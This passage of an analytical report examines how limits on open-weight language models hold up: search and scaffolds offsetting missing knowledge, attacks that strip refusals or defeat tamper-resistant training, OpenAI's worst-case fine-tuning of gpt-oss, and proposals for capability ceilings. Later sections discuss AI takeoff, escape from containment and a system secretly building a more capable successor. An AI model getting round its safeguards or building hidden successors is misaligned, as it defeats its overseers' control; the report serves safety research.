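Answering exam questions with the answers on the page is much easier than real work, where the model must decide what to look for, judge which sources are right and notice what is missing. Casper and colleagues therefore ask how an ignorant model with search would compare with a knowledgeable one on complex real-world tasks. Human experts search the web for answers in their own field better than non-experts do, so a knowledgeable model may have the same advantage. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models. The 2026 agent studies described below don't settle the question, because they vary the software around a model or the computation it uses rather than its knowledge.

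Searching may make up for some of what a limited model doesn't know. A model that knows little about locks and has to explain why one is jammed might not know the term "pin tumbler", so its first search may miss the best manual. But the first page it finds will probably use the term, and the model can then search again. Its disadvantage should shrink as it searches for longer. The disadvantage should last longest where the text gives no sign of a mistake, for instance when two manuals disagree and only an experienced locksmith would know which to trust.

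An experiment could measure how much of the disadvantage search removes:

share of the gap closed = (ignorant with search − ignorant alone) ÷ (knowledgeable with search − ignorant alone)

If a model that lacks the relevant knowledge scores 20% alone and 60% with search, and a model that has it scores 70% with search, then search closes 40 points of the 50-point gap, or 80%. The released Deep Ignorance models are poorly suited to this test because they are small and O'Brien and colleagues didn't train them to follow instructions or act as agents.

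Besides giving a model information, search may make it more willing to give harmful answers. *SafeSearch* (2025) found that models produced harmful answers at substantially higher rates with search than when answering from memory, especially after training that rewarded only useful answers. A test of an ignorant model with search should therefore record how often it refuses as well as how well it performs.

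A limited model can also get missing information from another model instead of a search engine. The other model's answers are added to the prompt as text, and the open-book results suggest that the limited model could use them. How well a limit works then depends partly on which other models the user can access.

### Gains expressed as training compute

How large are gains of this kind? The 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues, described earlier, measured them as

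compute-equivalent gain = (training compute needed to perform as well without the improvement) ÷ (training compute used)

For example, developers fine-tuned Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights, to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It then beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on tests of facts and mathematics. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tests was equivalent to multiplying training compute by more than 20. The table gives some of the survey's other estimates.

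| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning cost, as a share of original training | Cost of each answer, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer's tools | More than 20 | About 0.1% | Same |
| A web browser (WebGPT) | More than 13 | About 0.01% | Same |
| A few solved examples in the prompt | More than 26 on one set of tests, less on others | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Reasoning step by step | More than 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
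| An agent that divides work among copies of the model | More than 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
| A verifier that picks the best of 100 answers | More than 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times |

Weights that are hard to train would have blocked the first two improvements, which involved fine-tuning the model to use its tools, but not the next three, which need no training. The verifier does need training, but an attacker could train a different model for that job. Many developers now teach models to use tools before release, so an outsider may no longer need to train a model even for the first two.

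Each of these numbers applies only to particular tests. A calculator might improve a model's arithmetic as much as a twentyfold increase in training compute would, but it wouldn't help the model translate, whereas more training usually improves both. Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any single estimate.

### Thinking for longer

*Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates how much training compute an ordinary model would have needed to match a counterpart trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The estimates come from a fitted curve relating training compute to test scores. On a test of difficult science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times its training compute to match OpenAI's o1. Across several pairs of models and three tests, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times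 the ordinary model's compute, with a central value of around 10.

Only part of that gain is available without training. Epoch AI compared two versions of Anthropic's Claude and found that reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally. If the two effects multiply to give the total gain of about tenfold, each is equivalent to roughly a threefold increase in compute. Someone with a locked model that lacks reasoning training would get at most the gain from longer thinking, and possibly less, because the training also teaches a model to use the extra time well. The split is rough because it rests on a guess that the newer Claude was the older one with reasoning training added.

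Recent measurements of agents vary the amount of computation and keep the model fixed. The UK AI Security Institute gave agents different token limits for each task. About 8% of its narrow cybersecurity tasks were solvable only with 10 million tokens or more, and some took up to 50 million. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million improved results on software engineering tasks by about 25%. A tester who stops an agent at 1 million tokens would therefore underestimate what the same model can do.

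AISI also tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on simulated attacks against computer networks. Increasing the number of tokens from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59% and required no particular technical skill from the person running the model. Using a newer model improved performance more. On a simulated corporate network with 32 steps, the average number of steps completed with 10 million tokens rose from 1.7 for the oldest model to 9.8 for the newest, almost six times as many.

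The software around a model also affects what it can do. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a forecasting study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of real programming problems when testers put little effort into getting the best out of it, and 62.2% when they put in a lot.

*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) gives evidence that a scaffold can do more than bring out an ability the model already has. In its experiments, researchers trained student models to imitate a system made of a model and a scaffold. Students of the same size as the original model performed worse than the system they were copying. Larger students, longer written reasoning and simpler scaffolds narrowed or closed the gap.

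The paper also includes a proof that assumes certain search problems are too hard for shallow circuits. One such problem is finding out whether any route connects two stations on a huge railway map. A scaffold can keep a list of the stations it has visited and work through the map, while a model that must answer after a few words of reasoning can't follow a long enough route. If the assumption holds, the scaffolded system has an ability that the model alone lacks, so a developer can't prevent the gain by removing something from the weights.

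### Losing a safeguard without fine-tuning

Some defences against fine-tuning assume that an attacker needs to fine-tune the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that some tamper-resistant models, including ones protected by TAR, can lose their safeguards without fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar weakness in other open-weight models.

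The attacks could not have taught those models the harmful knowledge, so the models must have retained it. These results are about refusal, and they give no reason to think that a model would gain knowledge of a subject it never learned.

### What a stronger reasoner changes

As models reason better, limits that rely on their ignorance should weaken most on tasks where they can check their own work. A model that has read little about software flaws can still test an idea by running a program, then try again if it fails. According to The Decoder's news report *UK AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, extra computation helped most on tasks of this kind, and newer models gained more from it than older ones. Leaving a subject out of pretraining is therefore likely to lose its value sooner for hacking than for laboratory biology,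 where someone may have to run an experiment to test an idea.

In the same report, extra computation soon stopped improving results on HealthBench, a medical test. That fits the pattern, but it is weak evidence about models that lack knowledge. The models tested had presumably learned medicine, so they may have stopped improving because they had nothing left to work out.

A model will probably stay ignorant of experimental results that no available source contains, because even a strong reasoner can't deduce them or look them up. Not knowing what is in public papers will limit a model less as models get better at finding and combining those papers, but it is hard to say how fast without a comparison between models that have this knowledge and models that lack it.

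Refusal is different because better reasoning alone doesn't make a model more likely to help with a harmful request. But once someone has removed the refusal, a more capable model gives more useful help. It is unclear how well circuit breaking would work in a model that reasons well. O'Brien and colleagues tested it on small models and multiple-choice questions, which gave the models little chance to work around the scrambling.

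Better reasoning doesn't make a model's numerically locked weights easier to train, because the difficulty comes from the shape of the loss. But if the model can learn what it needs from a few pages in its prompt, its user has less reason to train it.

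## What has happened to limits on models already released?

People have removed the refusals from thousands of copies of released models. Stronger limits have hardly been tested outside the laboratory, because developers of widely used open-weight models rarely report building any. In the most thorough published attempt to add capabilities to such a model, OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible before releasing it. The model got better at biology, partly because it stopped refusing, but barely improved at hacking.

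### What developers report

Casper and colleagues read what developers had published about ten popular families of language models released in 2025. None of the developers mentioned tamper-resistant training, a category that includes unlearning. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, in varying detail.

| What the developer wrote about selecting data for safety | Model families |
|---|---|
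| A dedicated section | Granite-3.3 (IBM) |
| A paragraph | gpt-oss (OpenAI), Nemotron-Nano (NVIDIA), Phi-4 (Microsoft) |
| One to three sentences | Gemma 3 (Google), Qwen3 (Alibaba) |
| Nothing | DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek), EXAONE-Deep (LG), LLaDA-8B (GSAI-ML), GLM-4.5 (Z.ai) |

A developer may have used a safeguard without mentioning it. But some of the passages on data concern later safety training, not pretraining, so fewer than six developers may have left a subject out of pretraining. For the four families in the last row, outsiders have little reason to expect any built-in limit other than refusal.

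Casper and colleagues suggest that developers may not be using these techniques, may not be documenting them, or may not have versions that work well enough. Commercial pressure could also be a factor. When Amazon (2026) introduced its open-weight model Ergo in December, it promoted users' freedom to customise the model with their own data, which a lock that blocks all fine-tuning would remove.

The developers behind two releases in the summer of 2026 widened access in stages, which none of the ten had reported doing. One release was GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai had specifically trained to find software vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai gave selected security partners access first and held back the weights for two weeks of safety testing. It then released the weights under a licence that lets anyone modify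 the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

The journalists Baptista and Chen reported that GLM-5.3's protections were request screening, monitoring and refusal training. Only the refusal training stays with a downloaded copy.

The other release was Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines, which Axios covered in July in *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). The company held back the weights of a smaller version until it had finished testing. It writes in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that refusal can't be a durable safeguard in an open-weight model, and it treats data filtering as an open research question. Willison's *Inkling* (2026) describes the model card as much shorter than usual for an American lab and the document on training data as nearly empty, so outsiders have little basis for judging whether the company left anything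 out of the training data.

Some developers are still improving their models' refusals. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) describes further training that made NVIDIA's open Nemotron models safer in four areas. Its opening example is an analyst at a defence agency who asks for a summary of reports on a chemical accident, then asks how to cause one. This kind of training suits organisations that want to keep the limits.

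### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for harmful material, especially hazardous biology, and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. It also trained the model to refuse harmful requests.

Before the release of the two gpt-oss models, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) attacked the larger one in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and at least $1 million for computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. Their main method was reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers instead of giving it text to imitate.

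The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. This reduced refusals to nearly zero and had little effect on general ability. They then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Added training | Biology tasks, with a web browser | 264 practice hacking challenges, with a computer terminal and a browser |
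| Refusals before the attack | Frequent on one of the four main tests | None |
| Result compared with OpenAI's closed model o3 | One point ahead on one test, behind on three | Level or behind on every test |
| Result compared with other open models | Level or slightly ahead on three tests, clearly ahead on one | Not compared |

On four more biology tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio, the attacked model scored about the same as o3 on average. It beat a version of DeepSeek-R1 with web browsing by about three to five points.

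To find out how much an attacker has added to a model, one has to subtract what removing the refusals did by itself:

gain from added training = (score after removing refusals and training on the subject) − (score after removing refusals only)

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology scores to removing refusals and to the browser, so the scores are weak evidence that the model learned much new biology.

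The cybersecurity experiment is a cleaner test of whether training added new abilities, because gpt-oss had never refused in those tests and browsing rarely helped. Training raised the score on professional-level challenges slightly, but the difference was within the margin of error. On simulated computer networks, every model scored 0% without hints. The researchers also tried training the model on a stronger model's solutions and having it choose the best of several next steps, but neither gained more than four percentage points.

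So gpt-oss was hard to improve at hacking, even though nobody had built in a defence against such training. Wallace and colleagues found that most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning promising approaches too soon. An ability that depends on general competence can be hard to add with a small, specialised dataset.

That difficulty may not last. A year later, Z.ai also trained GLM-5.3 on practice tasks in controlled environments, and reported some of its largest gains in cybersecurity. But Z.ai was building a new version of its own model, with far more resources than Wallace and colleagues assumed their attacker would have.

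### Why the data filter seemed to do so little

Wallace and colleagues also checked whether reducing the biology data had limited gpt-oss. They compared it with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that performed similarly on general tests but had about twice as much biology-related pretraining data. After the same training to remove refusals, the two models did about equally well in biology.

This doesn't necessarily contradict *Deep Ignorance*, in which filtering kept models from learning hazardous biology. That filter removed almost every relevant document it could find, while OpenAI halved some biology datasets, and a model trained on half as many papers on a subject can still learn most of it. The comparison is also weak evidence about OpenAI's filter for hazardous text, because gpt-oss reused that filter from an earlier model and o4-mini may have had a similar one. Casper and colleagues note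 that developers often don't publish how much data they filtered, which makes such results hard to compare.

Wallace and colleagues didn't train gpt-oss on the documents the filter had removed, which would have tested the filter directly. They acknowledge that this training might have raised the scores further. Their study therefore doesn't show how long the model would continue to lack the missing knowledge under attack, or what resources it would take to restore it.

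### How the study affected the release

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) examines whether an attacker could raise the model to "High" capability under the company's safety policy. In biology, High means giving novices meaningful help with creating known biological threats. The company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the attacked model fell short of High in both subjects tested.

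OpenAI also asked whether releasing gpt-oss would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most of its tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues write that their results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

Wallace and colleagues hadn't fine-tuned the competing models in the same way as gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could get from those models, which would make gpt-oss look like a larger advance than it was. The comparison also has a weakness as a general rule for releases, because open models can still become dangerous through a series of small steps if every developer shows only that its model is slightly better than the last one. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend that developers consider absolute risk as well.

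They also expect that safe releases will eventually need new methods, and suggest ways, such as TAR and self-destructing models, to stop users from tuning a model towards certain tasks.

### Did later developers repeat the study?

Thinking Machines repeated part of this work by fine-tuning Inkling and its smaller counterpart to comply with harmful requests, then testing them on weapons-related and hacking tasks. The company reports that the fine-tuned models remained comparable to existing open models, but gives no scores.

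The training was meant to make Inkling comply, not to improve its skill in either subject, so the experiment shows what the model could already do once it stopped refusing, but not what an attacker could teach it. External testers examined the model before release and found no meaningful increase in risk over other open models.

Z.ai's position is less clear. Some of its staff worked on the framework by Tse and colleagues, which calls for worst-case fine-tuning tests before any open-weight release. The framework's account of GLM-5.3 describes safety evaluations but doesn't specify whether they included fine-tuning attacks.

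### Thousands of models without refusals

Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in the news outlet Transformer that in July one platform hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that their safeguards had been removed. This is a rough measure of how many modified models exist, because uploaders choose the tags, several entries may be versions of the same model, and private copies don't appear.

The count also concerns the removal of refusals, which adds no knowledge to a model. The 6,500 models are evidence that removing refusals is routine, but not that anyone has added missing capabilities.

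The uploaders' descriptions also don't show whether they added capabilities or only removed refusals. The creators of one modified version of GLM-5.3 advertise it for offensive hacking and claim that it has produced working malicious software. Z.ai had trained the original in cybersecurity, so any such ability may come from that training. Showing that the creators added to it would require comparing their version with a copy of the original modified only to remove its refusals.

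Tests of the GLM models suggest that refusals may offer little protection. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic removed GLM-5.3's safety restrictions and found that the model then complied with every harmful request in one set of tests. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's CAISI, describes the safeguards of that earlier model as mixed. CAISI found that they allowed the model to help develop software exploits, so for some tasks users did not need to remove any restrictions.

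Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing refusals increases dangerous capability more in larger models. In July 2026, AISI found that the leading open model was only four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking.

The hosting platform took down one modified model marketed for hacking in early October, but similar ones remained.

Casper and colleagues cite research showing that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. That finding doesn't show how much of the harm comes from removing limits and how much from adding abilities.

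### What nobody can observe

According to Casper and colleagues, the larger gpt-oss model had more than 3 million downloads a month, and anyone who downloaded it could have fine-tuned their copy in private. An attacker who wants to avoid attention has good reason not to upload the fine-tuned model.

Failed attempts also mostly go unreported, so the number of working modified versions that people post doesn't show how well a model's protection works. If five people post working versions, the protection may have stopped nobody, or it may have stopped 99.5% of the 1,000 people who tried.

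Attackers who never try because it would take too much effort leave even less evidence. A protected model might have few modified versions because the protection works, because the model isn't worth modifying, or because people chose one that was easier to modify. No tamper-resistant training was reported for any of the ten popular model families from 2025, so there is little evidence from real use about whether such training deters anyone.

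In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), a security consultant reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get past GLM-5.2's restrictions. This suggests that some people want to misuse the model and consider its refusals weak, but it doesn't show how many have tried or whether any caused damage.

Tse and colleagues recommend watching for indirect signs, such as abuse of similar models that companies run on their own servers. Researchers can also look for hidden marks in a model's weights or outputs that identify where the model came from. But Casper and colleagues report that common changes, such as fine-tuning or merging two models, can make current marks undetectable. Tracing a model's ancestry from its weights alone would require millions of comparisons for one large platform and would still miss private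 copies.

A company could learn more by offering fine-tuning on its own servers before it releases the weights, which Thinking Machines proposes as one stage of a gradual release. The company could then see failed attempts as well as successful ones. But an attacker who expects the weights to be released can wait and fine-tune the model in private.

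## Can a general-purpose AI be given a ceiling on its overall ability?

Nobody has shown how to give a general-purpose AI a ceiling on its overall ability. Researchers have proposed capping its hardware, forbidding it to change itself, splitting it into services with narrow jobs, and building it only from parts that people understand. One company has released software that it sees as a step towards the last of these. No developer appears to have built a general system with a ceiling and then tried to push the system past it. Even a working ceiling could be bypassed, because a capable system can make tools that do what it can't, and it can help build a successor without the limit.

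A ceiling that preserved the general weaknesses that held gpt-oss back at hacking would make a system hard to improve in many subjects at once, which limits on single subjects can't do. But developers can't filter out general ability the way they can filter out virology documents, because a model probably learns it from almost all of its training data. Most ceiling proposals therefore limit the machinery instead of the data.

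### What a ceiling would have to block

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) maps these pathways with a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to trace how failures combine into an accident. In its scenario, people build a "seed AI" that can improve its own hardware or software, and each version designs a more capable one. Barrett and Baum call this process a takeoff. A takeoff limit is anything that stops the process from starting or from reaching superintelligence.

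An AI could take off by getting more hardware, by developing faster hardware or by writing better software. Each of these could happen too quickly for people to intervene or slowly enough that they could, which makes six routes. A ceiling has to hold on all of them. If each of six limits had an independent 90% chance of holding, the chance that they all held would be 0.9⁶, or about 53%. (Those numbers are invented. Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities because they considered many of them too uncertain.)

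Takeoff limits differ from confinement, which restricts what an AI can affect, for instance by letting it only answer questions. Barrett and Baum are inconsistent about how the two combine. They write that containment fails if takeoff limits fail *or* if containment of the resulting superintelligence fails, but then explain this as an AI taking off *and* escaping. If each safeguard fails half the time, independently, the overall chance of failure is 75% on the "or" reading and 25% on the "and" reading. The "and" reading makes more sense, since a system that has exceeded its ceiling still has to escape. On that reading, even an imperfect ceiling adds some protection.

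### Caps on hardware and memory

*Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) gives the most concrete list of limits. It suggests several ways to keep a system with general intelligence no more capable than an average person.

One proposal is to restrict an AI system's storage. Under this proposal, more than 10 gigabytes is considered unsafe because the system could then carry a copy of Wikipedia. The preferred limit is about 10 million bits, which the computing pioneer Alan Turing once thought practicable for a machine that could pass as human in conversation. The proposal would also restrict working memory to two or three pointers to stored items, since people can hold only about seven things in mind at once.

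Another suggestion is to add delays modelled on Hick's law, a finding in psychology about how long people take to choose:

decision time = a + b · H

H is the entropy of the choice, which measures how uncertain it is, and a and b are constants. With equally likely options, H is 3 for eight options and 4 for sixteen, so doubling the number of options always adds the same delay.

The storage limits are far from current practice. A language model with 8 billion weights, like the Llama models in many of the experiments described earlier, takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which exceeds even the higher limit. Ten million binary digits would hold 625,000 such weights, while the models that Cloud and colleagues trained on simple children's stories had 28 million. Trazzi and Yampolskiy acknowledge that a system under such heavy constraints may be unable to show general intelligence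 at all.

Looser caps have the opposite problem. Limiting operations per second limits how fast a system thinks, but evolution may not have found the most efficient way to think, so a better-designed system might do more than a brain with the same number of operations. Trazzi and Yampolskiy conclude that developers would have to specify the system's internal processes too. They also argue that nobody can describe the limits of human thought exactly without first solving most of AI. A program with an exact description of which questions a person could answer in a given time, and how, could use it to pass for a person. In practice, a "human-level" cap could only be rough, and it would limit each machine separately, so an owner with enough money could still run thousands.

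The hardware caps also fail if the system can rent computing power online or rewrite its own code. In response, Trazzi and Yampolskiy propose encrypting the source code and building in a rule against self-modification. They add that a system with only human-level intelligence could not manipulate people into changing the code for it. This seems doubtful, because people of ordinary intelligence often talk each other into breaking rules. Trazzi and Yampolskiy ran no experiments, and they warn that preventing self-improvement might be very difficult and might conflict with keeping the system open to correction.

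### The argument over self-modification

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a ban on self-modification central to a proposal. Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* describes a powerful AI that is made of algorithms people understand and does not extensively modify itself. Its advantage might come from running on a very large cluster of computers. Its builders would constantly monitor what it was doing and which problems it was working on.

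Preventing an AI system from improving itself would make some control problems much simpler. A system that rewrites itself has to keep its goals and limits intact through every rewrite, and its makers may lose track of how it works. They can avoid much of this if the system stays as they built it. But the system would also lack whatever ability self-improvement would have added, and nobody knows how much that is.

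A commenter on the page replied that an AI modifying itself does not differ meaningfully from AI systems doing AI research. The commenter argued that researchers already use powerful software to develop AI and will rely on it more until human help adds nothing. Working without such software would mean building inefficient systems and coordinating so that nobody uses better ones, which the commenter considered doomed unless the world became convinced that the danger was extraordinarily severe.

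The commenter also considered a fear specific to self-modification, that an AI might design new AIs on its own. If it does so against its makers' wishes, they have already lost control of it, so the new AIs are not an additional failure. The one exception the commenter saw was that, if AI can improve extremely fast, a small project that has kept its outside competitors in check might be overtaken by a competitor its own system created.

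A defender of the proposal answered that this was the kind of scenario to worry about, because AI would probably help much more with making AI powerful than with keeping it under control. The defender gave the example of Eurisko, an early program that improved itself somewhat but left every problem of control to its programmer, Douglas Lenat. The commenter agreed that people can test a more capable AI by experiment but may have to judge its safety themselves, which could slow safety work down. But the commenter argued that AI would still be of some help with safety.

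Both positions have a weak point. Yudkowsky's proposal assumes that a known algorithm gives people a reasonably clear view of what the system is thinking. Current language models are a partial test of that assumption, because developers know the training procedure and a finished model doesn't rewrite it. Yet *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), a proposal from the London AI company Conjecture, says that people discovered many of GPT-3's abilities long after its release. Developers can evidently know how a system learns without knowing what it has learned. A ban on self-modification does keep past tests relevant, because the system people are running is still the one they tested. The commenter accepted that keeping the same design for longer can help in this way, but saw it as a modest gain in safety with some loss of performance.

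The commenter's argument is weak where it claims that the makers of a system have already lost everything once it acts against their wishes. A disobedient system of limited ability may be easy to switch off, but switching it off no longer solves the problem if it has secretly built a much more capable one. This could happen even without extremely fast improvement, as long as the new system stayed hidden for long enough.

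The two sides are closer on competition than they first appear. The defender claimed only that the proposal works if a well-funded project can give up the benefits of self-improvement without falling behind a smaller rival:

the restricted project stays ahead if (its advantage in resources) > (the gain it gives up)

Suppose a restricted project has ten times the computing power of a rival, and self-improvement multiplies the value of the rival's computing by four each year. After one year the restricted project is still ahead by a factor of 2.5, but after two years the rival has gained a factor of 16 and is ahead. The proposal could therefore work for a project that needs to reach one important threshold first. To work indefinitely, it would need the coordination that the commenter thought unlikely.

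### Building outside what is missing inside

A ban on self-modification covers the system's own code, but a general problem-solver can also change its surroundings. Yudkowsky's example on the Arbital page is the pocket calculator. People couldn't rewire their brains to do arithmetic better, so they invented calculators.

An AI that can't modify itself might do the same. Yudkowsky suggests that the risk grows with the gap between how the system thinks and how it would prefer to think. A system with a wide gap might need constant supervision, and its supervisors could still miss some attempts. Functional fixedness, one of the human biases Trazzi and Yampolskiy list as useful, seems to address this because it would make the system use objects only as people use them. But people make tools, so an AI with this bias could still make them.

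This is the most serious technical objection to a ceiling, and current models already do a mild version of what it describes. The tools and scaffolding described earlier raise what a model can do without changing its weights, but a person usually supplied them. *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024), a plan by two of Conjecture's leaders, includes an example in which the model made its own tools. In the Voyager project, the language model GPT-4 played the computer game Minecraft by writing short programs, which it stored as skills. Later skills could call earlier ones, so the system became able to do harder things without any change to the model itself.

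Leahy and Alfour think this can be made safe because programs are much easier to read than weights. People could review each new skill before it runs, pause it while it runs, or examine the record afterwards. Limiting the programs' complexity would then act as a sort of ceiling on the whole system. They admit that Voyager soon became untidy. It wrote sensible skills for crafting a chest and mining coal, then near-duplicates such as a second program for mining exactly five pieces of coal. Thousands of such programs would be harder to review, especially if the system had a reason to hide what one of them was for.

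Another response is to avoid building a single general problem-solver. In 2019 the researcher Eric Drexler proposed a large collection of AI services, each with a bounded task and bounded resources. A translation service, for example, would only translate and have no wider plans of its own. Drexler expected that such services could together do everything a general AI could do, including developing new services. His proposal is therefore a way to organise very capable AI that limits each service but puts no ceiling on their combined ability.

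### Cognitive emulation

Conjecture proposed making a system's abilities understandable so that they could be limited. The company calls computation that works without anyone knowing why "Magic", and it would use as little of this as possible. Its system would follow the steps of human reasoning, whatever software carried them out, so it would be good at chess, for example, for the same reasons people are. Because developers would understand each part, they could predict what the whole system could do and keep it within the human range. One test of success is whether these systems could replace the people in an organisation without much change in how it behaves.

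The argument for staying in the human range is that laws and institutions already cope, more or less, with human abilities. Conjecture did not claim that human thinking is inherently safe, or that its systems could safely run unsupervised. It expected slower progress than with ordinary methods, and it warned that malicious or careless users could still cause disaster. It also withheld most technical details because other developers were racing to build more powerful systems.

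*A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal* questions whether a system artificially limited to human level would be any safer than an ordinary one. It quotes Conjecture's chief executive, Connor Leahy, from an April 2023 Future of Life Institute podcast interview. Leahy expected that making the system superhuman would be straightforward, requiring little more than "changing variables", and that the safety argument would then no longer hold.

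If people understand a system's parts, they may find it easy to keep the system below a ceiling, but they can use the same understanding to raise that ceiling. The system's safety would therefore depend on who controlled its settings. Leahy likewise answered that the system would have to stay secure and that a responsible user would have to follow an exact procedure. Someone who downloaded an open-weight version would not be obliged to follow that procedure.

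The response suggests, for example, that it might help to exclude all code from the training data of a model that plans and coordinates work. Whenever the model needed software, it would have to write a request in plain English for a person or a specialised model to fulfil, and people could read every request. The planner would still gain the use of programming ability it lacks, so the limit only works while someone checks the requests and refuses any that shouldn't be fulfilled.

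By December 2024, cognitive emulation had become the last of five phases in Leahy and Alfour's roadmap. Conjecture had released Tactics, a platform for building AI applications, and an early version of a programming language for combining ordinary code with language models. Leahy and Alfour wrote that they had also done a fair amount of work on the later phases, though they presented the final one as speculation about where the work might lead. They also described a related idea, which was to train a model only on patterns of reasoning and then add facts one at a time, checking what it learned from each, but said this was too expensive for the company to pursue. Conjecture's undated product page, *Tactics*, describes the platform as the foundation of cognitive emulation and invites new partners. The programme has produced tools for building software in a more controlled way, but those tools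 are not evidence that the ceiling would hold.

### Might the world impose a ceiling of its own?

If AI stopped improving near human ability, nobody would need to design a ceiling. In its 2025 plan for the safety of advanced AI, Google DeepMind assumes there is no fundamental barrier at the human level and prepares for systems that go beyond it. This is a planning assumption, and a reasonable one for a developer that wants to be ready for powerful systems.

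A different kind of limit appears in Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. Luuk argues that however intelligent a system is, it often has to test its ideas in the real world, and tests take time. In the model, intelligence means skill at choosing which idea to test next. An agent makes the best available choice with probability β and otherwise picks at random. If a share r of the available ideas would work, its chance of picking a good one is

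π(β) = β + (1 − β) · r

The speedup from greater intelligence is the ratio of the two agents' chances. Take agents with β of 0.9 and 0.1. If half of all ideas work, their chances are 0.95 and 0.55, so the more intelligent agent is only 1.7 times as fast. If one idea in a hundred works, their chances are 0.901 and 0.109, and the more intelligent agent is about 8.3 times as fast. The ratio cannot exceed 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9, however hard the problem is.

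Luuk's simulations stayed within this bound. Completion time depended heavily on how long each test took. An agent that always chose perfectly finished in 9.4 units of time when tests were quick, as they might be in software, and in 902 when each test took a hundred times as long, as physical experiments might. Compulsory approvals slowed the more intelligent agents most, because those agents wasted little time on bad ideas. In the software setting, adding approvals cut a highly intelligent agent's advantage over an ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times.

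The bound follows largely from how the model defines intelligence. With β at 0.0009 for the weaker agent, the maximum speedup becomes 1,000, so the size of the limit depends on which agents are compared. The model also assumes that a test takes equally long whoever runs it. A real scientist may be faster than a colleague because they think of a better experiment, and the model doesn't account for this. Luuk acknowledges that it also leaves out knowledge gained by reasoning alone and discoveries that build on earlier ones. The simulations show what follows from an assumption and don't measure any real AI system.

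Luuk's argument is compatible with Google DeepMind's assumption, because Luuk's argument is about how quickly AI can get results and DeepMind's assumption is about how capable it can become. Slow experiments might delay a superhuman system's new medicine by years without keeping the system at human level. Slow experiments cause the least delay in purely digital work, as Luuk accepts, and that includes much of the work of designing better AI. Even there, a designer who can't learn enough from small models may have to pretrain a full-sized one to test an idea, and wait months for the result.

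### Why the ceiling does not pass to a successor

Every ceiling described here applies only to a particular system. The ceiling might be a speed limit on a chip, a rule in the source code or a restriction on how the parts fit together. A successor has its own chips, code and weights, so it will have the same ceiling only if its builders add it again.

A capped system can help build more capable AI even if the cap holds perfectly. People have built chess programs that easily beat them, so a designer can create a system with abilities the designer lacks. Barrett and Baum reason that since people can program better AIs, an AI with human-level general ability could do so too. A cap at human level would therefore be too high to prevent a takeoff. Even a much lower cap might not be enough. Their fault tree includes a system that is worse than people at most things but especially good at programming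 and AI research.

To keep a system from designing a more capable successor, a developer would have to limit its ability in AI research specifically. This would again be a limit on one subject, and it would be hard to define because AI research includes much of mathematics, programming and experimental design.

The alternative is to have each generation pass the ceiling on to the next. If this succeeds 95% of the time, the chance that the ceiling survives ten generations is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The builders would also have a reason to drop it. Luuk cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's observation that limiting a system's intellect limits its usefulness, and that if one system is too limited to start an intelligence explosion, another may start it instead.

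Luuk also argues that limiting intelligence faces a dilemma. If AI improves quickly, nobody can reduce a running system's intelligence in time. If it improves slowly, restricting its knowledge and its access to the world will work just as well. This argument applies only to lowering the ability of a system that is already running, whereas most of these proposals intend a ceiling that developers build in beforehand. Bostrom's point is harder to answer because it applies even to a ceiling that works as designed.

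The successor may also come from someone who never had the capped system. In a discussion of *Bounded AI might be viable*, one participant objected that persuading the leading companies to stop at a limited system would not be enough, since many others could soon build more powerful ones. The participant thought a bounded system should instead be used for a "pivotal act", a single intervention that decisively changes the situation. In the 2023 interview, Leahy described a gentler plan. Conjecture would use its systems to produce enormous wealth and offer people whatever they wanted in return for not building more general AI.

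## Is being hard to extend a safety asset?

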